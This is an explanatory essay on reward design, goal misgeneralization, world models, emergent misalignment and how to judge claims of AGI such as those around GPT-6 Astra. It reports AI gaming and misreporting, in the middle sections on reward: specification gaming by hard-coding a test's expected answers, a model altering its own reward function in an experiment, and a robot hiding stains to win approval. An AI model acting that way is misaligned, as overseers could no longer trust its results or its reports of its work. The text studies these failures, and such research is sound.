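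*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses the mirror image of this task, in which the agent must make opposite choices, and also gives the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid. The fifth condition allows a first step to shrink the difference between later choices but not to reverse their order. It fails when the choices must match, because left is then better than right after a first left but worse after a first right.

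A related reason, given in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), is that if two policies are optimal under the same Markov reward, any policy that mixes their actions must be optimal too. So no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

The designer could instead choose one acceptable policy and reward only that. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that the reward hypothesis is true if the goal is to follow one fixed policy, because the designer can express that goal with a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But a robot trained to use only the left bin would lose points for using the right one even when the left was full. The designer would also have to know the correct action in every situation, which leaves the robot little to work out.

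#### Adding memory

A better solution is to include the robot's first choice in its description of the situation. "At the second table" becomes two states, "at the second table after using the left bin" and "at the second table after using the right bin". The designer can then give 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise, so both acceptable policies earn 1 and both unacceptable ones earn 0.

Memory also allows for some attitudes to risk. In a case Bowling and colleagues describe, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the other number, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if it remembers the first number.

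The difficulty is deciding what to remember. By the last of 20 tables, a record of every earlier choice of bin has 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) possible values. The owner's task requires remembering only the first choice, which has two possible values. A designer who knows what matters can keep the memory small, but a robot that has to remember everything in case it matters will rarely encounter the same state twice.

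Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested how often a task has no suitable reward by generating random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also wrote an efficient program that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it needs an exact description of the environment. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which restaurant the robot will work in may therefore be unable to write one reward for it.

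Another solution is to give the reward several components. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that such a reward can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the two-table example, one component could give 1 for using the left bin at the first table and −1 for using it at the second, while the other does the reverse. Both acceptable policies total 0 on each component, and each unacceptable one totals −1 on one of them, so the designer can accept any policy with no negative total. Miura's result covers only policies that don't choose at random. A robot that tossed a coin at each table would also average 0 on both components and be accepted, although it would use different bins half the time.

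### What reward does to a policy

Even when a reward function could express the owner's goal, the one she writes may be wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. Suppose the owner gives a point for each plate stacked because she thinks stacking prevents breakages. A robot that stacks and unstacks the same plate ten times earns ten points without doing anything she values.

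A robot trained with a correct reward need not adopt that reward as its aim, and experimenters have trained agents that pursued something else. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued this in 2022 about methods that train a policy directly by making rewarded actions more likely. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it, and that computation need not involve the button.

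If the robot later discovers what the button does, Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and less rubbish would reach the bin. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

In response to the objection that training favours whichever policies earn the most reward, Turner argues that it equally favours anything that always accompanies the reward. For example, clearing every dish earned full reward when the diners had always left. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim.

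This reply works only as long as the reward matches the task. Suppose a supervisor gives a robot one point for each table that looks clean, and 3 tables in 100 have stains that the robot can't remove but could hide under a napkin. Over 100 tables, a robot that aims at clean tables earns 97 points, and one that aims at the supervisor's approval earns 100. Once a robot has tried hiding stains with napkins, training will favour doing so. But a robot with a habit of covering stains would also earn 100, without aiming at approval. The difference in score shows that training can push a policy away from the intended task, but not that training will push the policy towards aiming at reward.

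Part of the dispute is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent tries to bring about, from a success metric, which evaluates how well the agent did. Training can use reward as the metric for adjusting a policy even if the policy aims at something else. After training stops, the policy keeps its target states but nothing adjusts them. Agents that never stop learning, such as people, pursue their target states while learning continues to adjust them.

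In 2022, Turner thought a system would form its main aims before it knew anything about reward. But language models learn about reward from text before their reward training begins, so this training could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. In a follow-up, Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than he did before, but still predicts that ordinary reward training won't produce it spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

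That result concerns tampering, and Turner admits that nobody knows how to test reliably whether a system chooses ordinary actions because they bring reward. He also separates reward-seeking from *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking*, a discussion of the follow-up, doubts that this distinction is natural. It does seem to blur when the assigned task is to raise or lower a number.

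### Learning without a final solution

So far, the designer has been looking for a reward that leads to a good policy, after which training can stop. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* questions this approach. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue that researchers have concentrated on modelling environments rather than agents, and have treated learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. If learning is treated as adaptation, it has no natural end.

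Suppose one robot stops learning in January. It clears 95% of items correctly until the restaurant changes its menu and dishes in April, and only 70% after that. Another robot keeps experimenting, which limits it to 90%. Its accuracy falls to 75% in April and then returns to 90%. Over the year, the first robot averages about 76% and the second about 89%. If the menu and dishes had stayed the same, the first would have done better all year.

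Silver and colleagues also expect agents to keep learning, because an environment like the human world contains far more than an agent could store in advance. This is a good reason to prefer adaptation for a robot that will work in many places for years, but a weaker one for a machine that does one unchanging job, where further experiments only cause mistakes.

Mitchell's definition of learning as improvement with experience is hard to apply to continual adaptation. The second robot scores 90% in both January and December, so comparing those scores would suggest that it had learned nothing. To see what difference learning made, an evaluator would have to keep a frozen copy of the robot's policy and test it alongside the current one in December. She would also have to repeat her safety tests, because a robot that passed in March may be following a different policy by May.

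## Checking what training has produced

A good score on the training objective rules out many policies but usually leaves many others that would have scored the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns, the daily rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β and D separately.

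Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, because 0.3 − 1/10 and 0.7 − 1/2 both equal 0.2. In the model, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 4.5%. A program that fits β and D to the early counts may return either pair, depending on its starting guess. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two pairs, but more counts from the same weeks wouldn't.

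D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training.

### Training the same system again

One way to look for this ambiguity is to repeat the training and see what changes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting numbers, among other things. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier, varying only the random choices in its last stage of training. They tested all 80 on ordinary photographs, on damaged ones, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard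 deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies seemed interchangeable on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on the ordinary test was little help in predicting its score on the pixelated images. Average accuracy also fell, but that is a separate problem because it affected every copy. Even copies with equal scores often gave different answers. The answers of two ResNet copies differed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

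Models with equal scores can also differ in ways that matter socially. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested each model on a set of professions, measuring whether it treated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these results and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, so the models relied on gender to very different degrees.

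Comparing retrained copies of a model can't reveal a fault that they all share. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did help predict the diagnosis, so any copy that scored well would probably have used it too. If the copies agree, training reliably produces the behaviour, but the designer may still not want it.

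These 2020 experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, so the figures are not estimates for current systems. They are a reason to repeat the check on larger models instead of assuming that size removes the problem. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50, but its copies varied more when the contrast changed.

### Moving the goal

To find a fault that all the copies share, a tester has to create situations in which the intended goal and a likely substitute require different actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* did this in 2021 with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a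 wall.

When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened consistently across random seeds, so retraining alone wouldn't have exposed the problem. The reward was correct throughout, which fits Turner's argument that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce a policy that aims at it.

The fault was easy to reduce once the researchers knew what to vary. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) instead describes an agent that continued to learn, without any reward, on levels where the coin had been moved, and reports that it generalised to the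 correct goal.

#### What the agent was pursuing

The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply running to the right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times that it reached it. But training had also produced a second part, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference to them. So the part that chose actions favoured moving right, the critic favoured the wall, and neither had learned to favour the coin. A trained system may therefore not have a single goal for the tester to discover.

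In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines, and the training did not distinguish the two goals.

A substitute goal can also be something that is usually useful. The researchers trained an agent to open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Each chest required a key, so collecting every key looked like good planning. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

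The researchers also needed to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. In a small grid world, they calculated how likely a goal-directed agent would be to take each path, and how likely a simple device that reacts only to the cell in front of it would be to do the same. They used the two figures to estimate the probability that the path came from an agent. The estimate was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the wrong place and 0.07 for one that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where a tester has to judge competence less formally.

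Moving the goal in a test can prove that an agent has learned a particular substitute for it, but can't rule out other substitutes. An agent that finds the coin wherever it lies has not simply learned to run right, but it may have learned to collect anything round and yellow. To check for that, the tester has to think of the possibility and put a yellow ball in the level.

### Looking for a model of the world

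If a system contained an accurate model of its environment, or "world model", a tester might have more reason to trust it in situations she hadn't thought of. But *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict the results of actions, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Anyone who claims to have found a world model therefore has to specify what they found.

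#### The Othello board

Othello is a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. The model still predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

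The researchers looked for the board by training 64 small classifiers, called *probes*, one for each square. Each probe used the network's internal activity to classify its square as black, white or empty. The probes succeeded, but this is weak evidence by itself because the list of moves determines the board. A powerful enough probe might work out the position from activity that only recorded the moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises reliance on probes for related reasons and reports more direct evidence from several larger models.

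Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, did badly at first. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that this was because the network encodes a disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. Since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for black has no constant pattern to find. Linear probes worked well once the researchers changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". Such probes do little calculation of their own, so their success made it more likely that the network itself represented the board.

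Interfering with the network gives better evidence. Researchers altered the activity that represented a square, as if the disc there belonged to the other player, and the predicted moves changed to match. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that this shows the board representation helps to cause the network's moves. The experiment doesn't show that the network could use the same representation for anything else.

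#### A street map with impossible streets

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a high rate of legal moves is poor evidence of a world model. In its example, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes an illegal move only if that column is full. With columns 1,000 discs high, it picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

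Two positions can allow the same next moves and differ only much later, so Vafa and colleagues test longer sequences. They apply this test to a network trained on turn-by-turn directions from Manhattan taxi rides. The network should allow the same onward journeys after two routes that lead to the same junction, and different ones after routes that lead to different junctions.

The taxi networks did very well on ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, they usually found the shortest route, and their internal activity appeared to encode the taxi's location. But the map that researchers reconstructed from the predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when there were detours. Probing only for the taxi's current location would not have revealed these problems.

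#### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning one task better prepares a network for others that depend on the same structure. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then gave it 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system and adapted it to predict the rest, which it did poorly. They also adapted it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of solar systems, and searched for a formula that would summarise its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples, and some formulas didn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

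Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with Othello. When they adapted a network to predict the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task. This is compatible with the earlier interference experiments, because a representation can guide a network's moves without being complete or easy to reuse.

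Part of the orbit failure came from the network's design. The researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the trained network had only a rough map of space, which makes distances, and therefore gravity, hard to calculate. They instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors.

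What the network then learned depended on how many earlier positions it received. With 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force less accurately, at about 0.9. With only two, they recovered the force better than the ellipse, at about 0.999 and 0.9 respectively. Two positions close together in time give a location and a velocity, which is all that Newton's laws require to calculate the next position. Liu and colleagues call the 100-position result Keplerian and the two-position result Newtonian, because the astronomer Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and Newton later explained them by a force.

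The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so a designer who chose between the two by accuracy would have rejected the Newtonian network, which encoded the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but this experiment doesn't establish that. It used simplified orbits around a fixed sun, and the probes could only detect quantities that physicists already knew.

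#### What a competent agent must encode

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with enough skill must have learned a predictive model, whatever its design or training.

Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can have several parts to complete in order, such as "clear the window table, then fetch the cutlery", and its depth n is the number of parts. It can also offer alternatives. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. A world model here means an estimate of each probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines these estimates, with an error of at most

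√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals up to depth 51 must encode the probability to within about 0.11. If it does equally well up to depth 501, the error is at most 0.03. Even an agent with a failure rate of 90% must be accurate to within about 0.03 if that rate holds up to depth 5,001.

In the proof, a tester can estimate the probability of an event from the agent's choices alone, without looking inside it. Suppose she wants to know how often a glass slides when a robot nudges it. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the glass slides at most 40 times in 100 nudges, or it slides more than 40 times. The robot must commit to one with its first move, for instance by turning left for the first or right for the second. A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. If it switches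 when she lowers the number from 40 to about 30, the probability of sliding is about 0.3.

The theorem applies only when the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe them completely, the probabilities of moving between them never change, and every state can be reached from every other. A restaurant fails the last condition because no action can restore a shattered glass. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion holds even without complete observation.

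The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If a nudge has a 1% chance of tipping the glass over, the same agent with a 10% failure rate up to depth 51 could be wrong about that chance by 2 percentage points, twice the true probability. Its model might leave out the accident. The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at such goals while its policy provides no information about the probabilities.

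They also tested the recovery method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. But if an agent did well on average, the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent mastered deeper goals. This suggests that the conclusion can hold under weaker conditions than the proof assumes, at least in a very small world. Even that world has up to 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate, so the method would need much adaptation before anyone could use it on a robot with a camera.

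#### How the theorem and the experiments can both hold

The taxi networks are consistent with the theorem. If an agent must have an accurate model to do well on a wide range of multi-step goals, then an agent with an incoherent model should fail at some of them. The taxi networks had incoherent models, and although they could choose legal turns and usually find short routes, they couldn't cope with detours. Predicting the next turn, which they did almost perfectly, is closer to the immediate goals that the theorem excludes.

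The orbit network doesn't choose actions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the network shows how little a predictive model might contain. Richens and colleagues require such a model to give only the probabilities of what happens next. A network that continues ellipses accurately could do this for ordinary orbits without containing a law of gravity. The Othello probes, by contrast, tested for the present state of the board rather than the rules for how it changes.

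Richens and colleagues also emphasise that an agent need not use the model encoded in its policy to plan. The theorem therefore gives a designer a reason to test her robot on varied goals with many steps. If the robot succeeds, its policy contains a good deal of information about the restaurant. She would still need an experiment like the one on Othello to find out whether the robot uses that information when it acts.

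### Testing for a learner inside the trained system

Some systems can learn new tasks after their training has stopped. If a user gives a language model a few examples of an unfamiliar task in a prompt, the model may handle the next example, although none of its adjustable numbers has changed. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. A system that can do it has acquired a way of learning as well as a set of skills. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a foundation model, a large model that people adapt to many tasks, as a learning algorithm.

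To check for such a learner, a tester needs a task whose answer the system can't have stored, like Choi's random multiplication problem. Suppose a restaurant sorts eight kinds of dish between two racks. The tester tosses a coin to choose the rack for each kind, which allows 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and shows the robot where six of the kinds go. A robot that learns perfectly will get those six right and, on average, one of the other two, for an average score of 7 out of 8, while one that learns nothing will average 4.

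A robot may appear to learn faster in a real restaurant. If restaurants use only four rules and the robot practised with all of them, it might need only two well-chosen examples to sort all eight kinds correctly. But it would be recognising a familiar rule rather than learning a new one. Testing with random rules prevents this shortcut, but it doesn't show how the robot learns or whether it could learn something more complicated than a sorting rule.

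Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. The *base optimiser* is the training process, which searches for network parameters that score well on the training objective. A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained network that itself searches for options that score well on an objective of its own. A trained network need not be a mesa-optimiser. For example, training may select an image classifier for its low error, but the classifier just labels pictures and does no searching. If training does produce a mesa-optimiser, its objective may differ from the training objective. The paper calls the problem of matching the two *inner alignment*.

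*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes clear that the CoinRun agents are not evidence of a mesa-optimiser. An agent that searched for routes to the right would run to the end of the level, but so would one with a fixed habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. A tester could try to distinguish them with a level where the agent must first go left to reach the end. Finding that route would be evidence against the simplest habit, but a more elaborate habit might also succeed, so the tester would need to look for the search inside the network. Richens and colleagues cite recent studies suggesting that planning can emerge in agents that nobody designed to plan.

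Moving the goal also can't rule out every danger from a mesa-optimiser, because even one with the right objective might pursue it by bad means. For instance, a system that aims to make accurate predictions could make its predictions come true, and it would still pass a test that checked only its goal.

### Testing what training was not meant to change

Training can change behaviour that the designer did not mean to change and so had no reason to test. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took well-behaved language models and *fine-tuned* them (trained them further for a short time) to write insecure code. Afterwards, the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The spread of goblin references beyond ChatGPT's Nerdy personality was a much milder case of narrow training with wider effects.

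Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting harm as broad but uneven, varying from one test question to another. They tried different training schedules on one narrow task to avoid this harm, but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues, by contrast, had found that small changes in training could lead to very different behaviour outside the ordinary test.

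They also compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on the unrelated test questions. This could help explain why the effects spread, since an adjustment that suits the training task also alters how the model processes other questions. The overlap doesn't prove that the shared changes caused the harmful answers. Testing that would take an intervention like the ones on Othello-GPT.

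Because the effects are uneven, a tester can easily miss them. Suppose fine-tuning has spoiled a model's answers to 2% of the questions people might ask. If she tries 50 questions at random, the chance that she finds none of the spoiled answers is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 200 questions, that chance falls to about 2%. She also needs the original model's answers to the same questions so that she can tell which faults the fine-tuning introduced.

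A tester might do better by choosing her questions. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds for other models and tasks, she could use it to decide which questions to try first. She should still try some at random, in case some questions predicted to be safe are not.

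## Judging a claim that a machine is intelligent

When a company announces an intelligent machine, the public usually has to work out what the company means, whereas a designer testing her own robot can decide beforehand what it should acquire. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. ARC Prize had just given Astra a nearly perfect score on its hardest test, but wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI. Both accepted the same scores, so they must disagree about something other than Astra's test results.

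### Five questions about a claim

Suppose a company says that its table-clearing robot is better than people. A sceptical restaurant owner could ask five questions.

1. *What definition is behind the claim?* "Better" might mean faster, or it might mean fewer breakages.
2. *Who is in the comparison group?* If the robot breaks 3 items in every 1,000, experienced waiters break 2 and customers who clear their own trays break 8, the robot is better than customers and worse than waiters.
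3. *Where does the system end?* If a remote operator takes over at one table in ten, the robot and the operator earned the score together.
4. *What result would count against the claim?* If the company blames every breakage on the glass, no evening's work could show that it is wrong.
5. *Did the company fix the definition before it saw the result?* A robot exactly as good as the waiters would beat them by luck on about 10 of 20 measures, and the company could advertise those 10.

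*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* develops similar questions into a framework for judging definitions of AGI. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it specifies how independently the system must act, how precisely it sets the standard of comparison, and whether its rules stay comparable over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it, and who may change the rules. A company's interest in a verdict is a reason to want an outside check, though it doesn't make the verdict false.

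The paper applies the framework to a common argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare machines with a well-educated adult, but they require a machine to match that person across all ten abilities. The argument makes the same demanding-sounding comparison but counts only the tasks on which the machine does better. It may succeed if "many tasks" is enough, and it fails if the whole profile matters. The framework can't settle which reading is right, but it shows that the argument depends on an unstated choice between them.

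Definitions based on human mental tests and on learning efficiency get the best marks, with three highs and two partials each. A definition based on outperforming people at some set of tasks gets four lows. One author assigned all these marks, and the paper acknowledges that independent raters still need to test them. The marks also depend on the assumption that the definitions are meant to settle public claims. Someone who wants early warning of a dangerous machine might reasonably prefer a looser definition and accept some false alarms.

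### Definitions made for companies and contracts

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. This ties AGI to something people care about, but "most" could refer to the number of jobs or to the value produced. Suppose an economy has 60 workers who each produce $40,000 a year and 40 who each produce $100,000. A system that outperforms only the second group covers 40% of the jobs but $4 million of the $6.4 million in value, or 62.5%.

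The answer can also change after the system arrives. If competition from the machine cuts the price of the second group's work to $20,000 per job, that work is worth $0.8 million out of $3.2 million, or 25%, so the same system would no longer meet the definition. Some forecasters avoid this problem by fixing the date. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes a threshold of automating more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, judged by whether automation is feasible rather than whether employers have adopted it.

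An economic definition of intelligence can lead people to mistake a cheap machine for an intelligent one, since a machine can displace a worker just by costing less. It also leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. A company that applies the definition to its own products can emphasise the work its system does well when raising money and the work it does badly when regulators are watching.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly set a threshold of about $100 billion in profits for declaring AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early, and the threshold was meant to protect Microsoft from a premature announcement. It would be a poor measure of intelligence, because a company could pass by selling advertisements around a mediocre chatbot, while one that gave away a brilliant system would fail.

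By the time of Astra's launch, this conflict of interests no longer restrained OpenAI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman said AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" a few days earlier. Brockman could therefore say that AGI had arrived without contractual consequences, and Microsoft had less reason to contest the claim.

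Google DeepMind's *levels of AGI* rate performance and generality separately instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. The lowest performance level is emerging. Above it, a competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile, a virtuoso one reaches the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everybody. Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. Autonomy has its own scale, so a system can reach a high performance level while people still direct it. DeepMind rated the leading language models of the time as "emerging AGI" and thought that most earlier ideas of AGI matched "competent AGI", which no public system had reached.

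With several levels, a company can announce progress short of AGI, which may reduce the temptation to exaggerate. But DeepMind described what a good set of tests would require without supplying one, so a laboratory that chooses the tasks can influence its own rating. The rating also depends on how many tasks a system must do well on. A system at the 95th percentile on seven tasks and the 20th on three is an expert if "most tasks" is enough, but it isn't even competent if every task counts.

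### Applying the questions to Astra

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who also announced that AGI had arrived, specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Brockman's remarks are reasonable as a personal opinion, but other people can't check them without a definition or test.

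The definition in OpenAI's charter is the obvious one to try. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows. Both scores are higher than its predecessor's. But OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison, so these results can't show that Astra outperforms people. According to a 2026 EconoTimes article about the model's test scores, OpenAI also reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test comparing models' work with that of professionals.

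ARC Prize defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A perfect score on one kind of game could not establish this, and ARC Prize warned when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. Its grounds for refusing to call Astra AGI therefore predate Astra's result. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve the games with its Standard harness. Astra scored only 62.7% with that harness, so it falls short regardless of its score with OpenAI's own memory software.

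The comparison group for the games was about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. This group suits a claim that a machine learns as efficiently as an ordinary person, but not a claim based on the charter, which requires a comparison with people doing their own jobs.

ARC Prize has also changed the human standard since the test came out. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a system originally had to match the second-best of ten first-time players. The later rule uses the median player among those who finish a level. Suppose the second-best player takes 8 actions, the median player takes 12 and the system takes 16. The system scores (8 ÷ 16)² = 25% on that level under the original rule and (12 ÷ 16)² = 56% under the later one. The change makes parity with humans easier to reach, but it doesn't favour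 Astra over its rivals, because the same rule applies to all of them.

The boundary of the system matters for tools as well as memory. In another setup, Astra could write and run code, and it built a set of tools for each game, including a maze solver. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its software. Comparing costs also requires deciding what to count for the people. Astra's best run cost roughly 27 times the basic fee that ARC Prize paid its testers per game, but about 500,000 times ARC Prize's estimate of what the energy used by their brains would cost as electricity. The second ratio exaggerates the difference, since Astra's price covers much more than electricity.

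ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, a prediction that evidence could count against. In one of its runs with OpenAI's memory software, Astra used 52% fewer actions per level on average than the human standard, and ARC Prize reported that its expectation had failed. Brockman mentioned no result that would change his mind. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, did better by proposing a test. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but suggested trying it on ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had fixed for a bet at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Because the tasks predate Astra, neither man could have chosen them to suit its strengths or weaknesses.

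The table puts Astra through four kinds of definition.

| Definition | What it asks | Evidence about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Russell and Norvig) | Does it act to achieve the best expected outcome? | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer | Good at some tasks; no overall score exists |
| Psychometric (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Does it match a well-educated adult on ten abilities? | None from Hendrycks and colleagues, who scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5 | No score |
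| Efficiency (ARC Prize) | Can it learn any human skill as efficiently as a person? | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Matches people on one kind of game; no score for other skills |
| Efficiency (Chollet's formula) | How much skill does it gain for its priors and experience? | Nobody can calculate the terms exactly | No score |
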